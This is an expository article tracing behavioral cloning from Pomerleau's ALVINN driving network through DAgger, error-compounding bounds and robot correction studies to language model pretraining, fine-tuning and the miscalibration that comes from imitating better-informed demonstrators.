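# Imitation learning and behavioral cloning, from ALVINN to language model pretraining

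## Behavioral cloning and the ALVINN driving network

Imitation learning trains a machine to act from examples of someone else acting. A computer records what a person sees and does while driving a car or guiding a robot arm, and a learning algorithm then builds a program that responds to similar situations in similar ways. Engineers use the method when a skill is easy to show but hard to write down as rules. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces its simplest form to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, and *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) still describes that form as a foundation of large-scale robot control.

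The state is the situation in which the machine must act, such as a camera image. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The demonstrator is the person or program whose actions the learner should reproduce. Technical papers usually call the demonstrator the "expert", but the method does not require the demonstrator to be skilled. Imitation learning covers every method that learns a policy from a demonstrator's behavior rather than from a reward. Behavioral cloning is the simplest of these methods. It trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning on recorded states, using the demonstrator's action in each state as the label.

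*Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) gives the usual objective, which for $N$ recorded pairs comes to an average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state in the $i$-th pair, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to that action. The penalty for a pair is 0 when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, and it keeps growing as the probability falls toward zero. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average penalty small. Language model pretraining minimizes the same quantity, with text in place of steering. The formula does not include what happens after the action, so staying on the road affects training only in that the demonstrator's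 actions kept the car there.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs no demonstrator. It makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward the demonstrator seems to be pursuing.

*Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Urbančič and Bratko, 1995) credits Donald Michie with coining the term "behavioral cloning" in 1990. Michie and his colleagues worked with logs of skilled operators. In one project, described in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a fixed flight plan, and a program turned about 90,000 logged events into decision trees that could fly the plan. The trees flew smoothly but could fail completely in situations outside the range of the logs. ALVINN, the most famous cloned policy, is slightly older than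 the term, and its designer had already encountered the same weakness.

### The first ALVINN learned from drawings of roads

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a Chevy van the university had fitted with computers, a video camera and a laser range finder. He presented the system in November 1988 and published it the following year.

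The network in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) was tiny by current standards. It had 1,217 inputs: 960 for a 30-by-32-pixel video image, 256 for an 8-by-32 range image, and one feedback unit that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 steering outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right and one output for whether the road was lighter or darker in the current image. That output became the feedback input for the next image.

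This network learned from artificial road images, although popular accounts often say it learned from a human driver. Pomerleau thought it impractical to collect real images of enough roads in enough conditions, and moving the camera would have meant collecting them again. He instead wrote a program that drew roads, with nearly 200 adjustable parameters for features such as curvature, shadows and obstacles, and trained the network on 1,200 of its images. The program also used the road's geometry to compute the label for each image, which was the turn that would bring the vehicle back to the road's center a short distance ahead.

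After 40 passes through the 1,200 pictures, the network came within two output units of the right answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It also drove the Navlab along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Another group at Carnegie Mellon had driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, using hand-written image processing and a faster computer. Their software had taken many months to develop, whereas ALVINN's training took half an hour.

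The computer-drawn training images had several drawbacks. They took about six hours of computing to generate, and a network trained on gentler curves than the test road's handled a sharp one poorly. Pomerleau also judged that a program able to draw multi-lane or off-road scenes would be prohibitively complex. However, the generator varied the vehicle's position relative to the road center, so the training set included views from a badly placed vehicle, each paired with the turn that would correct it. A careful human driver provides almost no examples of such corrections.

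### Learning from a human driver

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the version of ALVINN that learned from a person. Pomerleau had reduced the network to its 960 video inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs. While someone drove the Navlab, the network was trained to match the driver's current steering direction, given the current camera image. This is behavioral cloning in the full sense, and Pomerleau identified two problems with doing it naively.

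The first is that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to recover after drifting toward the edge. The network will sometimes drift when it drives. Pomerleau had already written in the 1989 report that a network learning from real driving would also need examples of returning to the road center after a mistake.

The second problem is repetition. The network learned continuously as images arrived, and a long straight stretch of road produces many nearly identical examples in a row, all labelled "straight ahead". Training on only these examples overwrites what the network had learned about curves.

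His procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. The computer captures one camera image, shrinks it to 30 by 32 pixels and pairs it with the driver's steering direction.
2. Software shifts the image sideways seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, so that the van appears to stand up to 1.75 meters from its true position. Near parts of the scene move more than distant ones, to keep the perspective right. Each copy gets a corrected steering direction.
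3. The original and its 14 copies enter a buffer of 200 examples and push out 15 old ones: the 10 on which the network currently makes the smallest error, and 5 at random.
4. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error, makes one pass over the whole buffer.

The network learned to drive in about 50 cycles, using roughly 50 real camera images. This took around five minutes, with the person driving at about 4 miles per hour.

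The shifted copies address the recovery problem by adding off-center views that the driver never encountered to the training set, each paired with a turn back toward the road. Pomerleau had also considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) explains that he rejected this because someone would have to switch learning off during each swerve away from the center and on again for the return, or the network would learn to swerve off the road too. Swerving would also be dangerous in traffic.

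But where does the corrected steering direction come from, if nobody steered it? The thesis gives the rule. Assume that the driver is heading for some target point on the road, a distance $l$ ahead, and ask which arc would take the displaced van to the same point. If driving straight on from the new position would miss the target by a distance $d$, the radius of the arc is

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

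so a larger miss calls for a tighter turn. Pomerleau set $l$ to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds. He checked the rule against measurements of human drivers: at 50 kilometers per hour it answers a one-meter displacement with an arc of radius 594 meters, and people in the same position had steered arcs of between 511 and 1,194 meters. The rule is sensible, then, but it is still Pomerleau's rule. Fourteen of every fifteen new examples carried a label that no driver had given. ALVINN learned to follow roads from a person and learned to recover from an equation. The later DAgger algorithm takes the other route and asks the demonstrator to label the states that the learner gets itself into.

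The buffer addresses the repetition problem by keeping old examples of curves in training while the van drives along a straight road. The replacement rule further protects these examples, because once the network has mastered straight roads, the straight-road examples have the smallest errors and are removed first. If error were the only criterion, a bad example recorded during a lapse in the driver's attention would keep a high error and stay in the buffer until the network had learned to copy the lapse. The five random removals ensure that such an example eventually leaves the buffer.

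A further choice made the learning itself easier. Rather than switch on a single steering output and leave the rest at zero, Pomerleau trained the network to produce a hill of activation around the correct direction. A unit at distance $d_i$ from that direction, counted in units, had the target value

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

If the correct steering direction fell halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, their outer neighbors 0.80, the next pair 0.54, and so on, with lower targets farther out. Slightly different views of a road therefore had slightly different target outputs, whereas a single active unit would have jumped from one position to the next. ALVINN steered toward the center of mass of the activation around the most active unit.

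The trained networks drove on dirt roads, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. By the time of the thesis, the networks were driving at up to 55 miles per hour.

In his thesis, Pomerleau tested how much the image shifting and the buffer contributed. He trained three networks on the same 150-meter stretch of bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn, and tested them on a different 100 meters. The network trained without either technique soon drove off the right side of the path. The second, trained with image transformations alone (by then rotations as well as shifts), stayed on the path, but its position averaged 28.9 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimeters. The third, trained with both transformations and the buffer, reduced the average offset to 2.7 centimeters and the standard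 deviation to 14.8. The improvement is large, but it is better evidence about the effects of repetitive training data than about learning to recover from steering errors. Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning the final right turn, and he did not test a network with the buffer but no transformations.

### Shortcuts, and what later work calls causal confusion

One detail of the first ALVINN looks like a footnote and turned out to matter a great deal. Early in training, Pomerleau fed the lighter-or-darker feedback input with random values. The relative brightness of road and roadside rarely changes from one image to the next, so the correct output was almost always identical to the feedback input, and the network could have scored nearly perfectly by copying one to the other without looking at the road. Random values made copying useless. Only after the network had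 learned to judge brightness from the image did he supply the true value. (He later removed the unit altogether, having found that the network drove accurately without it.)

The network also learned shortcuts that Pomerleau had not prevented. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer largely by the ditch, which was now on the left. The recovery examples, made by shifting camera images sideways, created another shortcut. Shifting an image leaves an empty strip at one edge, and the first method of filling that strip smeared the painted lane markings across it. The length of the smear correlated closely with the corrected steering direction, so the network learned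 to steer by the smear, which real camera images do not contain. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

De Haan and colleagues described this kind of failure in general terms, calling it "causal confusion" or "causal misidentification". In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the light and the braking go together almost perfectly in the recordings. A cloned policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict the recorded actions very well. On the road it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. If the dashboard is hidden, the policy has to use what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead. A misleading cue like the light does little harm in ordinary supervised learning, because it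 holds in the test data too. In cloning, the learner's own actions produce the states at test time, which breaks the link between the cue and the correct action.

To test the idea, they added the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input in standard control tasks and Atari games, which made the policies worse. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving game GTA V, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but covered little more than half the distance and collided about twice as often.

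For some of the tasks, the comparison policies in these tests received random noise in place of the previous action. Pomerleau had done essentially the same to his feedback unit, although that unit reported brightness rather than steering. More importantly, he knew which input to scramble. Nobody knows this for a raw camera image, and recordings alone cannot in general separate a cause from a correlate. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act and observing the reward, or by querying the demonstrator. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance.

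When the misleading cue is the learner's own last action, the problem is now called the "copycat problem", a name from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). It is unclear whether copying explains why current robot policies still tend to get worse when they can see the past. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues measured how well each action could be predicted from the one before. Older policies, which output a single best guess, relied on the previous action more than the demonstrators had. Newer diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, relied on it too little. Park and Levine found that history still hurt performance with an endless supply of fresh simulated demonstrations, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause.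 Their policies with history performed worse even though they fit the demonstrations better. Park and Levine leave open whether the cause is copying or that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, give evidence for the second explanation. One of their simulated robots had to enter a seven-digit password, and so had to track how many buttons it had pressed. They trained the policy to predict that count explicitly, so that it would extract the right information from the past. This made the count more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the rate of successful entries from 56% to 19%. They attribute the drop to the demonstrations, which came from near-expert operators and contained too few corrections of mistakes.

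## Why a cloned policy's errors compound, and how DAgger corrects them

ALVINN's recovery problem affects cloned policies in general. After one mistake, the next action is more likely to be wrong too. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much error can accumulate this way.

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, so that the worst possible run costs $T$. Suppose also that a cloned policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

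$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's own cost. The square arises because a longer run gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$. Assume the worst: after one mistake the policy is lost, and it pays the full cost of 1 at every step from then on. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, and the expected extra cost is at most

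$$T\varepsilon_1 + (T-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T \;\le\; T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T) = T^2\varepsilon$$

because the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the sum comes to about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. It reaches the full amount only if they all fall on the first step.

A policy with a low error rate on the states it reaches *itself* is in a much better position. For such a policy, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that

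$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the policy's own states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run in which the learner makes all $T$ decisions, then gives the demonstrator the last decision, then the last two, and so on until the demonstrator makes them all. Each replacement changes who makes one decision, and the demonstrator makes every later one. The cost changes only if the learner and demonstrator disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ replacements gives a bound of $uT\varepsilon$.

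A driver on a wide, empty road can correct a steering mistake within seconds, so $u$ is small however long the drive. On a road along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then no better than $T^2\varepsilon$.

Take a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001. The first bound allows an extra cost of 10, out of a possible 100. The second, with $u = 1$, allows 0.1. Both are ceilings, but the large one is not an idle worry. Ross and colleagues quote a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

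$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to about 4.7 for the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$. A simple case gives exactly this formula. A learner has to write the same symbol over and over, from an alphabet of two, and its only input is the last symbol it wrote. After one slip it goes on copying the wrong symbol until a second slip turns it back. With the correct previous symbol as input at every step, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

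The comparison between 10 and 0.1 slightly overstates the second bound's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve on the learner's own states than on the demonstrator's. The learner's states include the unusual ones its mistakes lead to.

### The DAgger algorithm

To train a policy on the states it reaches itself, somebody has to supply the right action for those states. In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the demonstrator does this:

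1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a supervised learning algorithm trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions. So far this is plain behavioral cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the computer records every state it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the learning algorithm trains a new policy on the whole collection.
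5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

Early policies can be so poor that they spend their runs in states no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator make some decisions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round.

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two less practical remedies. One trained a separate policy for every time step, so a task of a thousand steps needed a thousand policies. The other, called SMILe, produced a random mixture of policies, some of them bad.

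Each new policy changes which states matter, so it isn't obvious that DAgger should settle on a good policy. The proof uses a result from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a choice before they see its loss. In each round of DAgger, the learner commits to a policy, and the loss is that policy's disagreement with the demonstrator on the states it then reaches. Retraining on all the data means picking the policy that would have had the lowest total loss in the rounds so far. For suitable loss functions, this strategy has "no regret", meaning that over many rounds the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

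That best policy has an average loss of $\varepsilon_N$ after $N$ rounds. At least one of the $N$ policies that DAgger trained must do as well as their average, so its loss on its own states is close to $\varepsilon_N$, and the $uT\varepsilon$ bound applies to it. Ross and colleagues show that, with unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ guarantees a cost of at most $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

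This guarantee requires a demonstrator who can say what to do in states it would never have entered, so a fixed archive of recordings is not enough. The guarantee is weak if mistakes are irreversible, because $u$ is then large. Some policy available to the learner must also match the demonstrator well across all the collected states, or $\varepsilon_N$ stays high. Finally, the loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear learners with a standard penalty on large weights meet that condition, but deep neural networks do not, so the theorem gives a reason to try DAgger with them but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

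### Falling off the track and getting stuck on walls

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The learner computed steering as a linear function of the pixel colors in a 25-by-19 image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 data points.

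More ordinary demonstrations did not help the cloned policy. The person's laps were nearly identical and contained little about how to recover. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds, and after 15 it did not fall.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps through a stage. The demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data didn't show Mario pressed against one. The cloned player often ended up in that position and stayed there. When DAgger's player did the same, the planner labeled the position with the action it would take, and the player learned to get free. DAgger's player covered about 2,980 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the planner share control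 in the early rounds raised this slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suspect that without shared control, the early data consisted largely of Mario stuck at the same wall.

In a third test, on handwriting, compounding hardly mattered. The learner read words letter by letter, with its guess at the previous letter as an extra input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

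### What log loss changes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the conclusion drawn from these results for more than a decade was too strong. The results had seemed to establish that a cloned policy's error grows quadratically with the length of the task, and that querying the demonstrator reduces this to linear growth.

They asked how many demonstrations a learner needs, rather than what a given error rate costs. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. Assume that the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and that its policy is among those the learner can choose. Then cloning with log loss guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

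$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $J$ now stands for expected reward instead of cost. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. If the whole run earns a single reward, such as 1 for arriving, the horizon drops out completely. The older analysis had an extra factor of $T$ in both cases.

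To see where that factor came from, suppose a policy disagrees with the demonstrator on 10 of the 10,000 steps in 100 recorded runs of 100 steps each, so that $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the ten mistakes fall in ten different runs, they can spoil all ten, and the average extra cost per run can reach 10, which is $T^2\varepsilon$. If they all fall in a single run, the average is at most 1. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so a bound based on it has to allow for the worse one.

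Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of runs that contain any disagreement between the learner and the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is deterministic, this share is the same whichever of them is acting, because they behave identically until they first disagree. The calculation therefore doesn't need to account for distribution shift. Log loss suits this measure because its sum over a run measures the probability that the policy would have chosen every action in the run.

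The result depends on using the same parameters at every step, so that the set of possible policies does not grow with the length of the task. If a learner has separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger can then do better than cloning, provided that mistakes are recoverable. Rajaraman and colleagues had studied such learners without assuming recoverability, and found that in the worst case the $T^2$ remains even if the learner can query the demonstrator without limit during its runs. They also noticed that cloning needs only one demonstration to make no errors in the example that Ross and Bagnell had used to show that the quadratic bound is tight. A bad policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ exists in that example, but cloning does not produce it.

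With shared parameters, querying the demonstrator has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $u = 1$, on which every learner, with or without queries, falls short by an amount proportional to $T/n$. Querying can still help a great deal on particular problems. In one of their examples, the demonstrator chooses its first action by a very complicated rule, but a wrong first action is easy to correct. A cloned policy needs many demonstrations to learn that rule, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

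A demonstrator that varies its actions at random is harder to imitate. The shortfall then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$, and the required number of demonstrations can grow with $T^2$ if every step earns reward and single actions have large consequences. Querying the demonstrator does not help in general in this case either.

The experiments support the theory under its own assumptions. Foster and colleagues tested cloned policies on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and on the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that a longer run was not worth more. The cloned walker's shortfall stayed about the same, and the cloned BeamRider player's shrank slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more data. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, which they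 attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy.

In all of these tests the demonstrator was a neural network, and the learner had the same architecture with newly initialized weights. The learner could therefore represent the demonstrator exactly, which no one can ensure when the demonstrator is a human driver.

This difference largely removes the apparent conflict with the kart and Mario results. A linear function of a tiny image probably cannot reproduce a person's steering, and Mario's planner used information that the learner's inputs did not contain. When no policy the learner can represent matches the demonstrator exactly, the problem is called misspecified. Some error then remains however many demonstrations the learner gets, and Foster and colleagues confirm that this error, by the usual per-step measure, can again introduce an extra factor of $T$. A linear learner has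 to recover from mistakes on every lap, whereas one that matched the driver would seldom need to. Ross and colleagues used only linear learners in these games, so their experiments do not show how much of the trouble a better learner would have avoided.

### Continuous actions and current robots

The bounds so far treat an action as either right or wrong. That works for discrete actions such as game buttons and words, but not for continuous ones such as steering angles and joint positions. If the demonstrator turns the wheel by 3.00 degrees and the learner by 3.01, that counts as an error, and differences like this will occur at almost every step. The error rate is then close to 1 and the bounds are useless, even though the learner may be driving well. A useful bound for continuous actions has to account for whether small differences stay small.

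Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a cloned policy's errors can compound even in systems that ought to be easy. In the systems they considered, the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, and the demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so similar states get similar actions. For some of these systems, any smooth deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone will have an error in operation that exceeds the achievable error on the demonstrator's states by a factor exponential in the horizon. Changing the training algorithm does not help, even if the new one is reinforcement learning on the recorded data.

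The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and a learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. The actions that stabilize one system destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning with squared error drifted badly. Diffusion policies did better, especially when they executed 4 or 8 actions at a time without checking the state in between, a practice called action chunking. Sending no commands eventually outperformed every learned policy.

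This is a worst case, and cloning can avoid it even with continuous actions, as it did on Walker2d. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator stabilizes the system. ALVINN created that kind of spread artificially by training on shifted images.

Robotics groups still add human corrections to cloned policies, usually with a modified form of DAgger, because labelling every state is awkward for a person who is not controlling the robot. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a version for a clothes-folding robot in which a person watches and takes over only when the robot fails, and the corrections are added to the training data. How often the person has to step in also indicates whether another round of corrections is worthwhile.

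Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, first trained a policy without this step, on about 3,500 hours of people remotely operating a pair of robot arms across 195 tasks. The policy could not fold a cardboard box. Another 10 hours of box folding, recorded under stricter instructions, brought it to only 24%. It had the general sequence right but failed at the small adjustments. They then added rounds of correction lasting 1 to 1.5 hours each, which they describe as crucial to good performance. People supplied about 30% of the data in the first round and 15% in the second.

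Training on the human corrections alone worked less well than mixing them with the rest of each run. One reason was that the earlier data came from robots inside a cage and the corrections from robots outside it, so the policy could respond to the setting instead of the task, a shortcut much like ALVINN's smeared lane markings.

In *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), people wearing instrumented grippers demonstrated how to fold a box and hang up a jacket. A robot policy cloned from these demonstrations completed on average 6.8% of the two tasks. After one round of 60 corrected runs per task it completed 50.7%, and after a second round 79.8%. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next round could address failures in steps the robot had not reached before.

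Not all of this gain comes from learning to recover. The grippers had recorded how people moved but not how hard they pushed, so the corrected runs were the first training data to include the commands a robot needs when it presses on something. The study also included no comparison with an equal number of uncorrected robot demonstrations. A policy trained on the corrected runs alone still reached 73.4%, but Liu and colleagues point out that such runs are hard to collect without a cloned policy to start from.

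## Language model pretraining and fine-tuning as behavioral cloning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the text so far as input, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and draws the next token according to those probabilities. In the terms of imitation learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state this formally. The first state is the prompt $x$, and each action simply joins the end of the text:

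$$s_1 = x, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

In pretraining, the state-action pairs come from a very large body of text. The demonstrated action $a$ is the author's next token, and the loss is the log loss of behavioral cloning, $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

Take the sentence "The cat sat down." and start from its first word. It yields four training pairs, here with invented probabilities:

| State | Author's next token | Model's probability | Log loss |
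|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The cat | sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The cat sat | down | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The cat sat down | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 8.52. The probabilities multiply to 0.0002, the model's chance of writing exactly this continuation on its own, and the negative logarithm of 0.0002 is also 8.52. Minimizing the loss token by token therefore maximizes the probability of whole texts.

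Every state in the table comes from the author's text, so the third pair begins "The cat sat" even though the model gave "sat" a low probability. When the model writes by itself, its own tokens become part of the state, which introduces distribution shift, as happened with ALVINN. Papers on language models often call the resulting growth in error "exposure bias".

The fit is looser when it comes to the demonstrator. ALVINN copied one driver at a time, whereas a pretraining corpus has a vast number of authors, and the policy that fits it best is an average over them:

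$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, k)$$

Here $k$ indexes the authors, and $P(k \mid s)$ is the probability that author $k$ wrote the text so far. After "The patient should", the average includes doctors, novelists and people selling herbal cures. As the text gets longer, the probability concentrates on fewer authors. No person followed the averaged policy, which is one reason alignment researchers dispute whether "imitator" is the right word for a model that predicts it.

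People who write training text have goals and surroundings that the text leaves out. A reporter who gives a football score has seen the match, but the model gets only the sentences before the score. Edited text also contains fewer mistakes and corrections than its drafts did, much as recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road.

Finally, a language model's environment is only the text. Writing a sentence about a bridge does not test whether the bridge would stand, whereas a steering error moves a car off course. *RL in Name Only?* calls this setup a "degenerate" decision problem because the state is just a list of past actions. The paper addresses reinforcement learning on language models, but the description also applies to cloning. The problem becomes less degenerate when a model runs programs or searches the web, since the text then includes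 results that the model did not write.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning in the ordinary sense, because someone demonstrates a task and the model trains on the demonstration. The prompt is the first state, the tokens of the example response are the actions, and the loss is the same as in pretraining.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made behavioral cloning a standard step in building assistants. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' example responses to about 13,000 prompts, so that it would answer requests instead of merely continuing them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human preferences.

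Many of today's demonstrators are models. *On-Policy Distillation* describes a typical case, in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, a public collection of reasoning problems with solutions written by the much larger model QwQ-32B. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its score rose quickly over the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts. After that it rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each further point took more prompts than the one before.

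A model has one advantage over a person as a demonstrator: it can supply its probability for every possible next token, as well as the token it chose. Training a student model to match a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. As *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows, fine-tuning on a teacher's text is a cheap version of it. Full distillation minimizes, in each state, the divergence

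$$\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Replace the sum with a single token $v$ drawn from the teacher, drop the part that does not depend on the student, and what remains is $-\log \pi_\theta(v)$, the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

### Demonstrators who know more than the model

Suppose someone asks when the first train leaves, and a demonstrator writes "9:40" after checking a timetable that is not in the text. A model trained on many such answers learns to answer this kind of question with a definite time, since no demonstrator wrote "I don't know". If ten departure times are equally plausible given the text, the policy with the lowest loss gives each a probability of 0.1, so it states one of them without hedging and is wrong nine times in ten.

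This is the argument of a forum post by the researcher leogao, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). With $h$ standing for whatever the demonstrator knew and the text omits,

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, h)$$

Sampling from the left-hand side is the same as guessing $h$ and then acting as if the guess were an observation. More training does not help, because even a perfect imitator does this. It assigns a well-calibrated probability of 0.1 to each time, but the sentence it writes is overconfident because it states one of those times as fact.

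The gap between demonstrator and model can be in skill as well as factual knowledge. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that is worse at arithmetic learns to use one too rarely. A demonstrator who knows less than the model teaches it to ask for information it doesn't need. The post describes reinforcement learning as a partial remedy because it can penalize confident errors directly, though only if the reward measures the right thing.

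Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Stick to What You Know* by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 opening exchanges from a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. They first split the demonstrators' answers into single claims and checked which ones the model already knew. Another model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge met this criterion.

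They then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers to rewrite and the same 302 refusals. In the first, the answers kept only known claims of this sort; in the second, half known and half unknown; in the third, only unknown ones. Each resulting model wrote biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages:

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Share of claims that Wikipedia supported |
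|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first went on to refuse often. Training on half as many unknown claims did about as much damage as training on the full number. Plausibly, a model learns from refusals to stop where its knowledge ends only if its other training examples don't teach it to continue.

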